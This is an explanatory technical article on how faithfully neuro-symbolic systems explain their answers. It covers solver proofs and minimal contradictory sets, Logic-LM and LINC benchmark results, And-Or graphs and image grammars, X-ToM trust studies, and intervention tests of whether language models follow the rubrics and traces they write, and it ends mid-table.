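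Some solvers can return a contradictory subset of the constraints, known as an unsat core, but it may not be minimal. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a fallback for solvers that return none, which removes constraints one at a time. If the rest are still contradictory, the removed constraint stays out. If the rest can all be true together, it goes back in. The constraints that remain after each has been tested form a minimal contradictory set.

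Someone who wants to know why the boiler must be off will learn more from this set than from the log, because the set shows which premises they could dispute. If the pipe has not burst, for example, this argument fails. But the set does not record what the solver did. Suppose the premises also included q itself, because someone had looked in the cellar. Then q, "if q then r" and "not r" would form a second minimal set. The solver might have found the contradiction through the burst pipe, while the user sees a set that mentions only the flooded cellar. The minimal set gives sufficient grounds for the answer, but strictly speaking, only the log, or a proof taken from it, faithfully explains the solver's work.

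For hard problems, the log is an exact record but can run to millions of steps, too many for anyone to follow. The proof may also be unsuitable for a human reader, because solvers produce proofs for other software to check. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) presents a method that reduces the solver's proof to a series of small steps meant for people.

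Some contradictions are hard to handle this way. One example is a large network of rooms joined by corridors, with a lamp in each corridor. Each room has a rule that the number of its lit corridors must be odd or must be even, and an odd number of rooms have the "odd" rule. No arrangement of lit lamps can satisfy every rule, because each lit lamp is counted in two rooms, so the sum of the rooms' counts is always even, while the rules require it to be odd.

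That argument is short and readable, but resolution cannot express it directly because it cannot add up odd and even numbers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that resolution proofs grow exponentially long on some networks. A minimal contradictory set doesn't help either. If every room connects to the rest, dropping any one room's rule makes the puzzle solvable, so the minimal set includes every room's rule.

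### Contradictions built from a template

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Δ1-LLM*, try to obtain minimal contradictory sets without any search. A language model extracts a list of statements from a text, and a program called Δ1 inserts them into a fixed template. For three statements, the template is:

- p
- q, or not p
- r, or not p, or not q
- not p, or not q, or not r

These four lines always contradict each other, and removing any one of them ends the contradiction. The proof is known in advance, and a language model then puts it into ordinary words.

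The mathematical guarantee is sound, but the template, not the text, introduces the contradiction. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the text says that patients with a bacterial infection tend to have a high white-cell count, that a high count often brings fever, and that fever with infection typically requires antibiotics. These rules are consistent, since a patient can have an infection, a high count, a fever and a need for antibiotics at the same time. Δ1 adds the claims that the patient has an infection and that the four conditions cannot all hold. The accompanying explanation then reports a conflict between the need for antibiotics and the diagnosis.

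Any four unrelated statements would produce a "conflict" of the same form. Xu and colleagues say that the method makes implicit assumptions explicit and shows which of them cannot coexist, but in this example the text does not imply the assumption that causes the conflict. A minimal contradictory set explains an answer only if every member except the negated conclusion comes from the question's own formulas.

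### Logic-LM and its four kinds of formula

*Logic-LM* uses a different formal language and solver for each of four types of problem.

| Type of problem | Example sentence | What the translator writes | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | If the circuit is complete and has the light bulb, the bulb glows | Facts and if-then rules | Pyke, which uses forward and backward chaining |
| First-order logic | A Czech person wrote a book in 1946 | Formulas about "all" or "some" objects | Prover9, which uses resolution |
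| Constraint satisfaction | The blue book is to the right of the yellow book | Variables, their possible values and limits on them | python-constraint, which searches for values that fit |
| Analytical reasoning | Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios | Constraints that can include numbers and lists | Z3, which tests whether constraints can all hold |

For the books, the translator gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes `blue_book > yellow_book`, without having to work out the order.

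An example in first-order logic asks whether the television series *Black Mirror* is popular. GPT-4's formulas state the following:

- *Stranger Things* is a popular Netflix show.
- If a Netflix show is popular, Karen binge-watches it.
- Karen downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it.
- *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show, and Karen does not download it.
- If Karen binge-watches a Netflix show, she shares it with Lisa.

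If *Black Mirror* were popular, Karen would binge-watch it and so download it. She does not download it, so the answer is "false". The minimal contradictory set leaves out the statements about *Stranger Things* and Lisa, just as the earlier one left out anything about Tuesday.

The main results date from 2023. The table gives the figures for GPT-4, without the optional step in which the model repairs its formulas.

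| Dataset | Chain of thought, % correct | Logic-LM, % correct | Formulas that ran, % | Correct when they ran, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (deductions about fictional creatures) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter (generated facts and rules) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| FOLIO (first-order logic, written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
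| AR-LSAT (law school admission questions) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

Logic-LM beat chain of thought on four of the five datasets. In a separate test on ProofWriter, its advantage was much larger on the questions that needed the most steps than on those that needed none. This fits the idea that a solver handles long deductions more reliably.

On AR-LSAT, more than half of Logic-LM's correct answers came from ordinary chain of thought, which it fell back on when a solver could not run the formulas. Only 32.6% of the formulas ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer, so solvers correctly answered about 19.6% of all the questions. Logic-LM's overall accuracy was 43.0%. A user would have to know whether the solver or chain of thought produced a given answer before treating the formulas as its explanation.

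### LINC and the meaning of "uncertain"

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar system from about the same time, with Prover9 as its only solver. The language model translates each problem ten times, Prover9 runs on each translation separately, and the system returns the most common answer. This reduces the effect of a single bad translation but makes the final answer harder to explain. Seven translations might all lead to "true" through different proofs, and although each proof is faithful to its own run, the final answer also depends on the vote.

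With LINC, GPT-3.5 scored 96.4% on a sample of ProofWriter and GPT-4 scored 98.3%, 26 points more than GPT-4 scored with chain of thought. On FOLIO, which was harder, LINC raised the score of StarCoder+, a small open model, from 41.8% to 56.0%, but GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought. That difference could easily be due to chance. Olausson and colleagues removed 22 of the 204 FOLIO problems because they contained errors, whereas Logic-LM's FOLIO score covers all 204.

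In a test of what the prover contributed, the models wrote the formulas and then predicted the answer themselves. They generally did no better than when they answered without written reasoning. As with Codex's unexecuted programs, writing in a formal language helped little unless a solver ran the result.

LINC also made different mistakes from chain of thought. On FOLIO with GPT-4, its "true" and "false" answers were right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the statements that were true or false, compared with 75% for chain of thought. It answered "uncertain" far more often, mainly because translations into logic lose information.

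In one problem, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry has read the book *Walden*. The translator wrote `Reads(Harry, Walden)` but never stated that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. Prover9 correctly reported that the formulas leave open whether Harry gained knowledge. An "uncertain" result can therefore mean that the question has no definite answer or that the translator left out something obvious. The prover cannot distinguish these cases because it receives only the formulas.

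Wrongly answering "uncertain" does less harm in many settings than wrongly answering "true", so this pattern may suit some uses. Chain of thought more often erred in the other direction, for example by arguing that A must be true because B is true and A implies B.

### Faithful to the formulas, right about the question

*Logic-LM* promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but faithfulness and correct formulation are separate issues. The paper calls reasoning unfaithful when the conclusion does not follow from the preceding reasoning. By that standard, the solver's answer is faithful to the formulas even when the formulation is wrong. In one of the paper's error cases, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote `Dan > Eve`, and the solver applied that constraint just as it would have applied the correct one.

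The solver's answer applies to the user's question only if the problem is formulated correctly. Making the formulas match the text is a translation problem.

Contradictory formulas are especially misleading. Suppose the translator writes p and "if p then q", but mistakenly adds "not q". These premises can't all be true, so adding either "not r" or r produces a contradiction. A prover that tests only "not r" will report a valid proof that the boiler is off. The minimal contradictory set can expose the mistake. If it contains only p, "if p then q" and "not q", then the premises contradict each other even without "not r".

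*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses such sets to repair translations. When its solver reports that a problem has no solution, the system extracts a minimal contradictory set and prompts the language model to reconcile it with the original text, repeating this several times if needed. The set identifies a specific conflict for the model to fix, whereas Logic-LM's repair step relied on the solver's error messages. With those messages, the share of GPT-4's FOLIO formulas that executed rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of the executable formulas fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Either method could miss `Dan > Eve`, which is valid syntax and may be consistent with the other clues.

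### How much the formal language matters

The same problem can usually be written in several formal languages, and the choice affects how often the translator succeeds. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four languages using seven language models, with eight styles of prompt. They allowed no fallback to chain of thought, and they split accuracy into two parts. Let *N* be the number of problems, *E* the number whose formulas ran and *T* the number that the solver then answered correctly. Then

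- execution rate = *E* / *N*
- execution accuracy = *T* / *E*
- overall accuracy = execution rate × execution accuracy = *T* / *N*

A low execution rate means the translator often broke the language's grammar, while low execution accuracy means it wrote grammatical formulas that led to the wrong answer.

| Formal language | Solver | Average overall accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pyke (if-then rules) | Pyke | 45.83 |
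| Answer set programming (rules with two kinds of negation) | Clingo | 53.94 |
| First-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library | Prover9 | 60.36 |
| First-order logic in standard notation | Prover9, after automatic conversion to NLTK | 65.29 |

The study used 500 problems from PrOntoQA, 600 from ProofWriter and 204 from FOLIO, but the averages cover only the first two datasets. FOLIO uses concepts that are practically impossible to express in Pyke or answer set programming, so Beiser and colleagues tested FOLIO problems only with the two versions of first-order logic.

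The gap of nearly 20 points between Pyke and standard first-order logic is large compared with the standard errors of just under 3 points. The 5-point gap between the two notations for first-order logic is less certain. Both notations have the same meaning and go to the same prover, so any real difference must come from how easily the models write them.

The order also changed from model to model. DeepSeek-8B averaged only 1.43% with Pyke, and Llama-8B only 6.78% with answer set programming. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answer set programming was the best of the four at 88.82%, with a limit of 20,480 tokens (the pieces of text that models produce). With a limit of 2,048, the model often reached the limit before finishing.

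Many errors were specific to one language. Models omitted line breaks that Pyke requires. Answer set programming has one symbol for "this is false" and another for "there is no proof of this", and models mixed them up, producing invalid expressions such as `-not p1(wren)`. The distinction also affects the answer, because PrOntoQA treats anything that does not follow from the premises as false, while ProofWriter treats it as unknown. A reader who doesn't know which convention applies can misunderstand a formula even though its meaning is exact.

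The names in a formula can also mislead a reader. In an earlier paper, *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) argue that a translator does better with `Rains → WetStreet` than with `p1 → p2` because the names carry extra information. A solver treats the two formulas identically. If the translator used the name `WetStreet` for a statement about dry streets, the solver would not detect the mismatch. In this respect the names are like the comments in a Faithful CoT program.

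### When the model does as well without a solver

Beiser and colleagues also had each model answer the questions unaided, either directly or with a chain of thought. This table gives the best score from any run.

| Model | Best unaided, % | Best with a solver, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-8B | 68.8 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 87.4 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 99.2 | 96.0 |
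| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.0 | 99.8 |

The solver made a big difference to three of the smaller models and almost none to the strongest ones. The comparison favours the solver, because each figure in the last column is the best of 64 runs and each unaided figure is the best of four.

Wang and colleagues found the same with four of the strongest models of 2025. Adding a solver changed the models' average accuracy across PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction by between −0.25 and +0.63 percentage points. All four already scored above 96% on every dataset without a solver, so there was little room for improvement.

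Wang and colleagues therefore generated harder problems. The two methods did about equally well on problems with up to five steps of reasoning, but the solver was 14 points ahead at 14 to 17 steps. It kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the easiest problems, while chain of thought kept 62.2%. The solver's deductions did not get worse with depth, but the translator made more mistakes as the number of formulas grew, such as using symbols inconsistently.

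As the researchers increased the number of distracting facts and rules, the solver's accuracy also fell less, from 86.7% to 83.7%, compared with a fall from 83.0% to 77.0% for chain of thought. The true gaps may be larger, because the team discarded generated problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's.

For short deductions, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to use a solver with a strong model. Explanation is a separate reason, because even a highly accurate model's chain of thought may not be faithful to how it reached its answer.

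### Selecting the premises before the proof

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for problems whose premises are scattered through a longer text. A language model turns the text into a graph whose nodes represent rules and constraints as well as people, objects and categories. The system retrieves the part of the graph near the question, and a language model removes whatever looks irrelevant. A router then chooses one of three solvers, Z3, Prover9 or Pyke, and the language model writes the solver's input.

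SymbolLKG averaged 78.7% on the five datasets that Logic-LM used, against Logic-LM's 74.5%. It did much better on AR-LSAT (57.9% against 43.0%) but worse on FOLIO and ProofWriter. The comparison is not controlled, because the figures for Logic-LM and chain of thought are identical to the GPT-4 results published in 2023, while SymbolLKG used the newer Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the difference may therefore come from the model rather than the graph or the router. SymbolLKG is also slow, taking about 122 seconds per logic problem, over 99% of it in calls to the language model.

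A minimal contradictory set leaves out s after the solver has established that the contradiction does not need it. SymbolLKG uses a language model to try to prune s before the solver runs. If the model removes "if q then r" by mistake, the solver will report that r is unknown, and its explanation will be accurate for the remaining formulas. A reader would have to compare the pruned graph with the original text to discover the error.

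Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the solver guarantees only the validity of the argument, and that mistakes in extracting the premises can carry through to the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require several documents, the system gave an exact-match answer to 73.8% of questions, against 62.7% for the best rival. For these questions, a language model writes the answer using the selected part of the graph and the original text. The graph may well help the model find the right facts, but it is not executed, so the solver's guarantee does not apply.

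## And-Or graphs as a record of parts and alternatives

An And-Or graph shows how premises combine to give an answer, which a set of formulas does not. The graph starts from a goal and splits it into smaller goals, and each split shows whether all the smaller goals are required or just one. The graph can also keep the alternatives that failed, which a finished proof leaves out.

### How success passes up the graph

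The goal is at the top of the graph, in a node called the root. Directly below an And node are its parts, which are all required. Directly below an Or node are its alternatives. A leaf has nothing below it, so the solver has to settle it in some other way, such as looking it up in a list of facts. UT Austin's *Solution to an AND/OR Graph* gives the rule for the other nodes:

- An Or node succeeds if at least one node directly below it succeeds.
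- An And node succeeds if every node directly below it succeeds.

The problem is solved if the root succeeds. A solution graph is the part of the graph that shows that it does. It contains the root, one successful alternative below each Or node it reaches, and all the parts below each And node it reaches.

Suppose a shop wants to know whether a parcel can go out today (P), and it has four rules:

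- P if Q and R
- P if S
- Q if T
- Q if U

The only known facts are R and U. With a meaning for each letter, the graph looks like this:

```
P  the parcel can go out today (Or)
├─ both of these (And)
│  ├─ Q  a vehicle is available (Or)
│  │  ├─ T  the van is working        fails
│  │  └─ U  the car is working        succeeds
│  └─ R  a driver is on duty          succeeds
└─ S  a courier can collect it        fails
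```

U succeeds, so Q succeeds. R succeeds too, so the And node succeeds, and therefore so does P. The solution graph consists of P, the And node, Q, U and R. It explains why P holds. The parcel can go out because a driver is on duty and a vehicle is available, and a vehicle is available because the car is working. The facts U and R, the two rules that link them to P, and "not P" form a minimal contradictory set. The solution graph also shows how the members of that set fit together.

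The failed branches show why the solution does not use S. The program contains no fact stating that a courier can collect the parcel, and no rule from which the solver could derive it. Similarly, the failure of T explains why the shop is not using the van.

S failed only because the solver found no support for it, and a courier might be free without anyone having recorded it. A solver that tries the vehicle and driver first can stop as soon as P succeeds, without trying S. The accurate answer to "why not by S?" is then that the solver didn't try it. If the van were also working, there would be two solution graphs, and the solver might choose between them by the order in which someone typed the rules. To explain the search as well as the result, the record has to show which nodes the solver visited and when.

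### From problem reduction to logic programming

Problem reduction, or splitting a problem into smaller ones, is one of the older ideas in AI. *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) described SAINT, an MIT program. Integration suits the approach well. Integrating *x* + cos *x* requires integrating both terms, which makes an And node. A hard integral that any one of several techniques might solve makes an Or node.

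By the end of the decade, problem reduction was an established field. Nilsson's *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1970) treated it as one of three main approaches, alongside formal logic and searching through the possible states of a problem. In 1973, Martelli and Montanari published a search algorithm for it that Nilsson later called AO*. UT Austin's "The AO* Algorithm" explains that the algorithm stores an estimated cost with each node and links the node to those above and below it. In the simplest version, the cost of an And node is the sum of the costs of its parts, and the cost of an Or node is the lowest cost among its alternatives.

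Kowalski (1974), in *Logic for Problem Solving*, connected problem reduction with formal logic. He read a sentence of the form "B if A₁ and … and Aₙ" as a statement that can be true or false, as a method for solving B by solving A₁ to Aₙ, and as a procedure B that calls the procedures A₁ to Aₙ. This is the basis of logic programming, where a program is a collection of such sentences and running it means trying to solve a goal.

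Rules map directly onto And-Or graphs. Rules with the same conclusion become alternatives below an Or node, and the conditions within one rule become the parts below an And node. The shop's four rules are therefore a small logic program. Backward chaining searches its graph from the root down, and forward chaining works up from the facts.

Kowalski also saw a weakness in the usual form of problem reduction, which treated the parts of a problem as independent even though they often are not. For example, *x* is a grandparent of *y* if *x* is a parent of *z* and *z* is a parent of *y*. Suppose that Ann is Bea's parent, Carl is Dan's, and the problem is to show that Ann is Dan's grandparent. Each part succeeds on its own, because Ann is a parent of somebody and somebody is a parent of Dan, but *z* would have to be Bea in the first part and Carl in the second. The solver has to find a single *z*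 that works for both, and a solution graph that omits the values of the variables would not show whether it did.

### And-Or search in recent theorem provers

Researchers still use And-Or search, particularly in software that proves mathematical theorems. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each state of the proof is an Or node, because any one successful action is enough to prove it. Each action is an And node, because it may produce several new states that all need a proof. For example, an action might split a claim about whole numbers into a case for even numbers and a case for odd ones.

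The search picks the action that looks most promising and then works on whichever of the resulting states looks hardest. If that state can't be proved, the action has failed and the easier ones don't need to be proved. The prover can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which gives a much better answer to "why not?". For the parcel, this would mean having proof that no courier can come, rather than just having no record of one.

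*A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026) combines And-Or search with a conventional prover. Before the search, a language model extracts reusable tactics from existing proofs. A tactic is a step that replaces a goal with simpler ones. The prover attempts each goal first. If it fails, the system applies tactics, and each application adds an And node with the new goals below it. Success passes upwards by the same rule as in the parcel example. Although the tactics came from a language model, the And-Or tree records exactly which of them the proof used.

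*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) suggests that users may find And-Or trees more intuitive because each goal appears as a separate problem. But in a deep tree it becomes difficult to track which goals still need a proof. Isabelle and Lean, two programs for writing formal proofs, internally use something closer to a tree with only Or nodes, where each node lists all the remaining goals. For the parcel, the list containing P leads either to the list Q, R or to the list S. The list Q, R then leads either to T, R or to U, R, and U, R contains only facts.

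*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* uses lists of this kind for small searches and a structure inspired by And-Or trees to organise the larger proof. Software could redraw a successful search through lists as an And-Or solution graph. The graph would accurately show the proof but not the search, which might, for example, have proved R separately on several branches.

### Many solutions in a small graph

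An And-Or graph can represent many solutions compactly. If a goal has five required parts and each part has four alternatives, the graph has one And node for the goal, five Or nodes for the parts and 20 leaves, or 26 nodes in total. A solution graph contains one of the four leaves for each part, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 solution graphs. Each has 11 nodes, so drawing them separately would take 11,264 nodes.

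With *n* parts and *k* alternatives for each,

- number of nodes = 1 + *n* + *nk*
- number of solution graphs = *k*ⁿ

A fifth alternative for every part adds only five nodes but raises the number of solution graphs to 3,125.

This helps meet the requirement that a person can inspect the representation, because 26 nodes are few enough to read. But the count assumes that every alternative for one part is compatible with every alternative for the others. If some combinations are impossible, the graph needs extra constraints between its branches, which make it harder to read. The chosen solution graph, with its 11 nodes, also doesn't show why the solver chose it over the other 1,023. The facts ruled out every other solution in the parcel example, but in computer vision many solutions are usually possible to some degree, and the choice depends on numerical scores.

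### Image grammars

Grammar links the use of And-Or graphs in logic to their use in vision. Kowalski uses the example "The little mouse likes cheese". A sentence requires both a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A noun phrase can be a determiner, an adjective and a noun, or a noun alone. "The little mouse" uses the longer alternative and "cheese" the shorter one. The resulting tree, which linguists call a parse, is a solution graph.

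Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher, and his colleagues applied the same idea to pictures. Park, Nie and Zhu (2016), in *Attribute And-Or Grammar for Joint Parsing of Human Attributes, Part and Pose*, trace the approach to pattern recognition work from the early 1980s, which Zhu and David Mumford later developed into image grammars based on probability. In an image grammar, an And node splits an object into parts, and an Or node gives alternative ways to split it or alternative types of part. The solution graph for a picture is its parse graph, which records the parts the system recognised, where they are, and how they relate.

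Their grammar for the human body has 14 basic parts, such as the head, the torso and the left lower arm. These combine into an upper body and a lower body, which together form the whole person, making 17 parts in all. The parse graph also assigns attributes such as age group, hairstyle and whether the person is wearing glasses. Each part has nine possible types, one for each combination of three sizes and three proportions of the box around it. A reader can therefore learn the size and proportions of the box around an arm from its recorded type, but little about the arm itself.

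The system looks for the parse graph with the highest score. If *g* is a parse graph and *I* is the image, the score is

*S*(*g*, *I*) = *S*ₐₚₚ(*g*, *I*) + *S*ᵣₑₗ(*g*)

The appearance score *S*ₐₚₚ measures how much each region of the image looks like the part assigned to it. The relation score *S*ᵣₑₗ measures how well the parts fit together, based on how often their types occur together and on where they lie relative to one another. Both are built from logarithms of probabilities, so less negative numbers are better. Here is an invented example in which two people are standing close together:

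| Candidate for the left lower arm | Appearance | Relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's arm, in full view | −0.2 | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| A half-hidden arm beside the left upper arm | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

The neighbour's arm looks more like an arm, but it is in the wrong place, so the system chooses the half-hidden one. The parse graph and its scores explain this choice faithfully. If the system had chosen the neighbour's arm, a user could see at once which part was wrong and tell from the scores whether appearance or position caused the error. A network that outputs only "running" or "walking" doesn't provide this information.

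However, Park and colleagues' method adds one part at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial graphs. It therefore does not search every possible parse graph, and it can discard a partial graph that would have led to the best complete one. It is accurate to say only that the chosen graph had the highest score among those the search completed.

### Detectors at the leaves

The image appears only in the appearance score, which a deep neural network computes. The network also proposes the regions where each part might be. The parse graph shows why −0.9 was good enough for the half-hidden arm, but not why the network gave that score. The graph would look the same whether the region had the outline of a forearm or the network had learned to associate arms with a certain kind of sleeve.

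This is the same gap as the one between a translator and a solver. It is worse in one respect, because a reader can compare a program with the wording of the question, but a detector's score has no wording to check. A reader can check whether the detector was right by looking for an arm in the region, but this doesn't show what the detector relied on.

The division of work between the grammar and the network can also change. An earlier version of the model had a separate score for links between attributes and part types, such as between a female person and a blouse-like upper body. In the 2016 version, Park and colleagues left those links to the network. The parse graph still shows the attribute beside the part, but the grammar no longer contains the reason for pairing them.

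Park and colleagues note that committing to a single branch at an Or node is often a disadvantage when the image is ambiguous, and that grammars are therefore less accurate than neural networks. Using a network for the leaf nodes recovers some of that accuracy but leaves more of the computation unexplained.

### X-ToM and its three parse graphs

Even a faithful parse graph may be of little use to someone who can't take it in. Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, tried to choose explanations to suit the user. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else believes. Their system used three parse graphs:

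- the machine's own interpretation of the image
- the user's interpretation, as inferred by the machine
- the machine's interpretation, as inferred by the user

In the training game, the user saw a blurred photograph and had to answer a question such as whether the person in it was walking or running. The user could ask about body parts from a list, for example where the left arm was. The system answered by sharpening a circular region of the photograph and updated its estimate of what the user had understood.

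Each region illustrated one of three ways the machine could find a body part. It could detect the part directly from the image, infer it from smaller parts already found (an upper body from the arms and torso), or infer it from a larger part (a right leg from the outline of the lower body). The last two use the structure of the And-Or graph. In 500 test games, however, 55.3% of the regions illustrated direct detection, where the graph adds least to the explanation.

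A neural network chose which region to reveal, after training on games with online workers. The test games show that keeping track of the user made the explanations shorter:

| Who chose the regions | Games | Users who answered correctly | Average number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 |
| The same system without its estimate of the user | 500 | 77.1% | 28 |
| Three graduate students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 |

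The students needed the fewest regions, so the system's choices were far from the most economical.

### Measuring justified trust

For the main experiment, Akula and colleagues wanted to measure whether people trusted the machine when they should and distrusted it when they should. Let *C* be the cases that the machine gets right and *W* the cases that it gets wrong. Let *C*ᵤ and *W*ᵤ be the cases that the user expects it to get right and wrong. In outline,

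- justified positive trust = |*C* ∩ *C*ᵤ| / |*C*|
- justified negative trust = |*W* ∩ *W*ᵤ| / |*W*|

where the bars mean the number of cases and ∩ means the cases that two sets share. If the machine is right about eight images out of ten and a user expects it to be right about all ten, positive trust is 100% and negative trust is 0%. Blind faith therefore earns only half the marks. The experiment applied these measures to the nodes of the parse graphs, separately for each of the three ways of finding a part. A further measure, reliance, combined the two.

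Akula and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision, to three groups. One group used X-ToM, one saw only the machine's answers, and one saw the answers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a result. Afterwards, everyone predicted how the machine would do on new, unblurred images.

The X-ToM group scored significantly higher on positive trust, negative trust and reliance (p < 0.01). Saliency maps did no better than answers alone. The X-ToM group also rated its explanations as more useful, sufficient and detailed, but the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of confidence, understandability, accuracy or consistency, or in how quickly they answered.

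This measure is much better than asking people whether they trust a system, because it compares their expectations with what the machine does. But the experiment cannot show how much the And-Or graph contributed, since the X-ToM group had a dialogue as well as a different kind of explanation, and no group had the dialogue without the graph. Some test questions also asked which small part of an image most helped the machine infer a larger part, which saliency maps are not designed to show.

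Better predictions do not establish faithfulness either, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system would also help users predict when it was wrong. A test of faithfulness would have to interfere with the machine, for example by switching off the inference from larger parts to smaller ones, and then check whether the explanations changed to match.

X-ToM's explanations may also have given up a little faithfulness to be more helpful. The network that chose the regions was rewarded when users answered correctly, felt confident and were satisfied, with a deduction for using too many regions. No part of the reward depended on how well the chosen regions represented the machine's reasoning. In one example, where the question was whether a person was walking, the three regions with the most influence on the machine were all of the right arm, but X-ToM showed the left arm, the right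 arm and the lower body. Akula and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it surely is for someone trying to recognise a blurred figure, but the three regions of the right arm would better show someone what the machine relied on most.

### CX-ToM and explanations of an ordinary network

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, report the 120-person study again and add a larger one. They describe And-Or graphs as inherently explainable but say that such simple models usually perform worse than deep neural networks. In the larger study, they therefore explained VGG-16, a standard image-classification network, and did not use the And-Or graph.

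The explanations were "fault-lines", the smallest sets of visible features that would have to change for the network to give a different answer. For example, changing the answer from goat to sheep might require adding wool and removing the beard and horns. Participants studied 25 images with one type of explanation and then predicted the network's answers for eight new images. Each group had either 12 non-experts or five experts. The table shows justified trust for some of the groups.

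| Explanation | Non-experts, % | Experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map of important regions) | 29.2 | 39.1 |
| LIME (regions found by altering the image) | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| TCAV (the influence of concepts such as stripes) | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| Fault-lines | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Fault-lines chosen to suit the user | 72.1 | 74.5 |

Most of the gain came from the fault-lines themselves. Choosing them to suit the user added only three or four points, which is weak evidence of a benefit in groups this small.

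These results are further evidence that people can predict a system better when an explanation uses recognisable parts and features. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness than the X-ToM results, because VGG-16 does not compute its answers from fault-lines. Similarly, when researchers fit an And-Or graph to a network that is already trained, the network does not compute its answers from the graph. Akula and colleagues also removed "noisy" features and fault-lines by hand, since they had no automatic way to filter them. If VGG-16 relied on a feature that made no sense to a person, this step could have deleted it from the explanation.

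## Structured reasoning that a model writes but does not execute

VGG-16 did not use fault-lines to produce its answers, and a language model might not use the structures it writes. For example, a model asked to mark a chemistry answer might fill in a rubric item by item and then write a grade. No software computes the grade from the items. The model writes the grade as it would write an answer after a chain of thought, with the question still in its input, so nothing guarantees the first premise, that the answer comes from the structure alone. A teacher might therefore change a rubric item, expecting the grade to change, and find that it doesn't. The model might still rely on the rubric, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

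### The intervention test

A rubric is easier to experiment on than prose because a fixed rule *f* computes the grade from it. A researcher edits the rubric *r* to get *r*\*, keeps the question the same, and has the model write a new answer *y*\*. The new answer matches the edited rubric if *y*\* = *f*(*r*\*). With prose, a researcher can usually see only whether the answer changed, because there is no fixed rule for working out what answer an edited paragraph implies.

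Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on twelve language models in *Breaking the Chain*. In one example, a student explains why each successive electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom. The grade is the number of rubric items marked true. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight items true and correctly gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item about how potential energy relates to ionisation energy from true to false, leaving six true items. Given the same student answer and the edited rubric, the model gave a grade of 6, consistent with the edit.

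The original grade of 7 would not have shown this, because a model's answer can match the structure it wrote even if the model didn't use that structure. Another example is a Python function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the model writes a trace in which `y = 4` and answers 8. The model has both the code and the trace, and both imply 8. If the researchers change the trace to `y = 7`, the trace implies 14 while the code still implies 8.

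Because the edited trace is false, 8 is the better answer for someone who wants to know what the function returns. But a model that answers 8 did not need the trace to get there, so it would be wrong to take the trace as the explanation of the answer. More seriously, the edit may change how the model works. The model might normally take its answer from the trace and use the code only when the trace looks wrong. A failed test therefore shows that the structure need not determine the answer, but not that it played no part before the edit.

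### Results on four tasks

Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which the structure has a definite consequence:

| Task | What the model writes before its answer | What the researchers edit | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | A rubric of true-or-false items | Items in the rubric | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC (checking factual claims) | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Some of those answers | 178 |
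| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | A formal query about the table | Columns or operators in the query | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what a function returns) | The values of variables at each step | One of the values | 788 |

The researchers replaced the model's structure with the right one if it was wrong (a "correction") and put an error in if it was right (a "counterfactual edit"). They tested open models from the Qwen, Falcon, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode to make the comparison fair, so the results may not apply to models that write a long chain of thought first.

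The table gives the average over the twelve models. The last column counts only problems where the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit.

| Task | Matched the model's own structure, % | Matched the edited structure, % | Matched both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| TabFact | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 30 | 23 |

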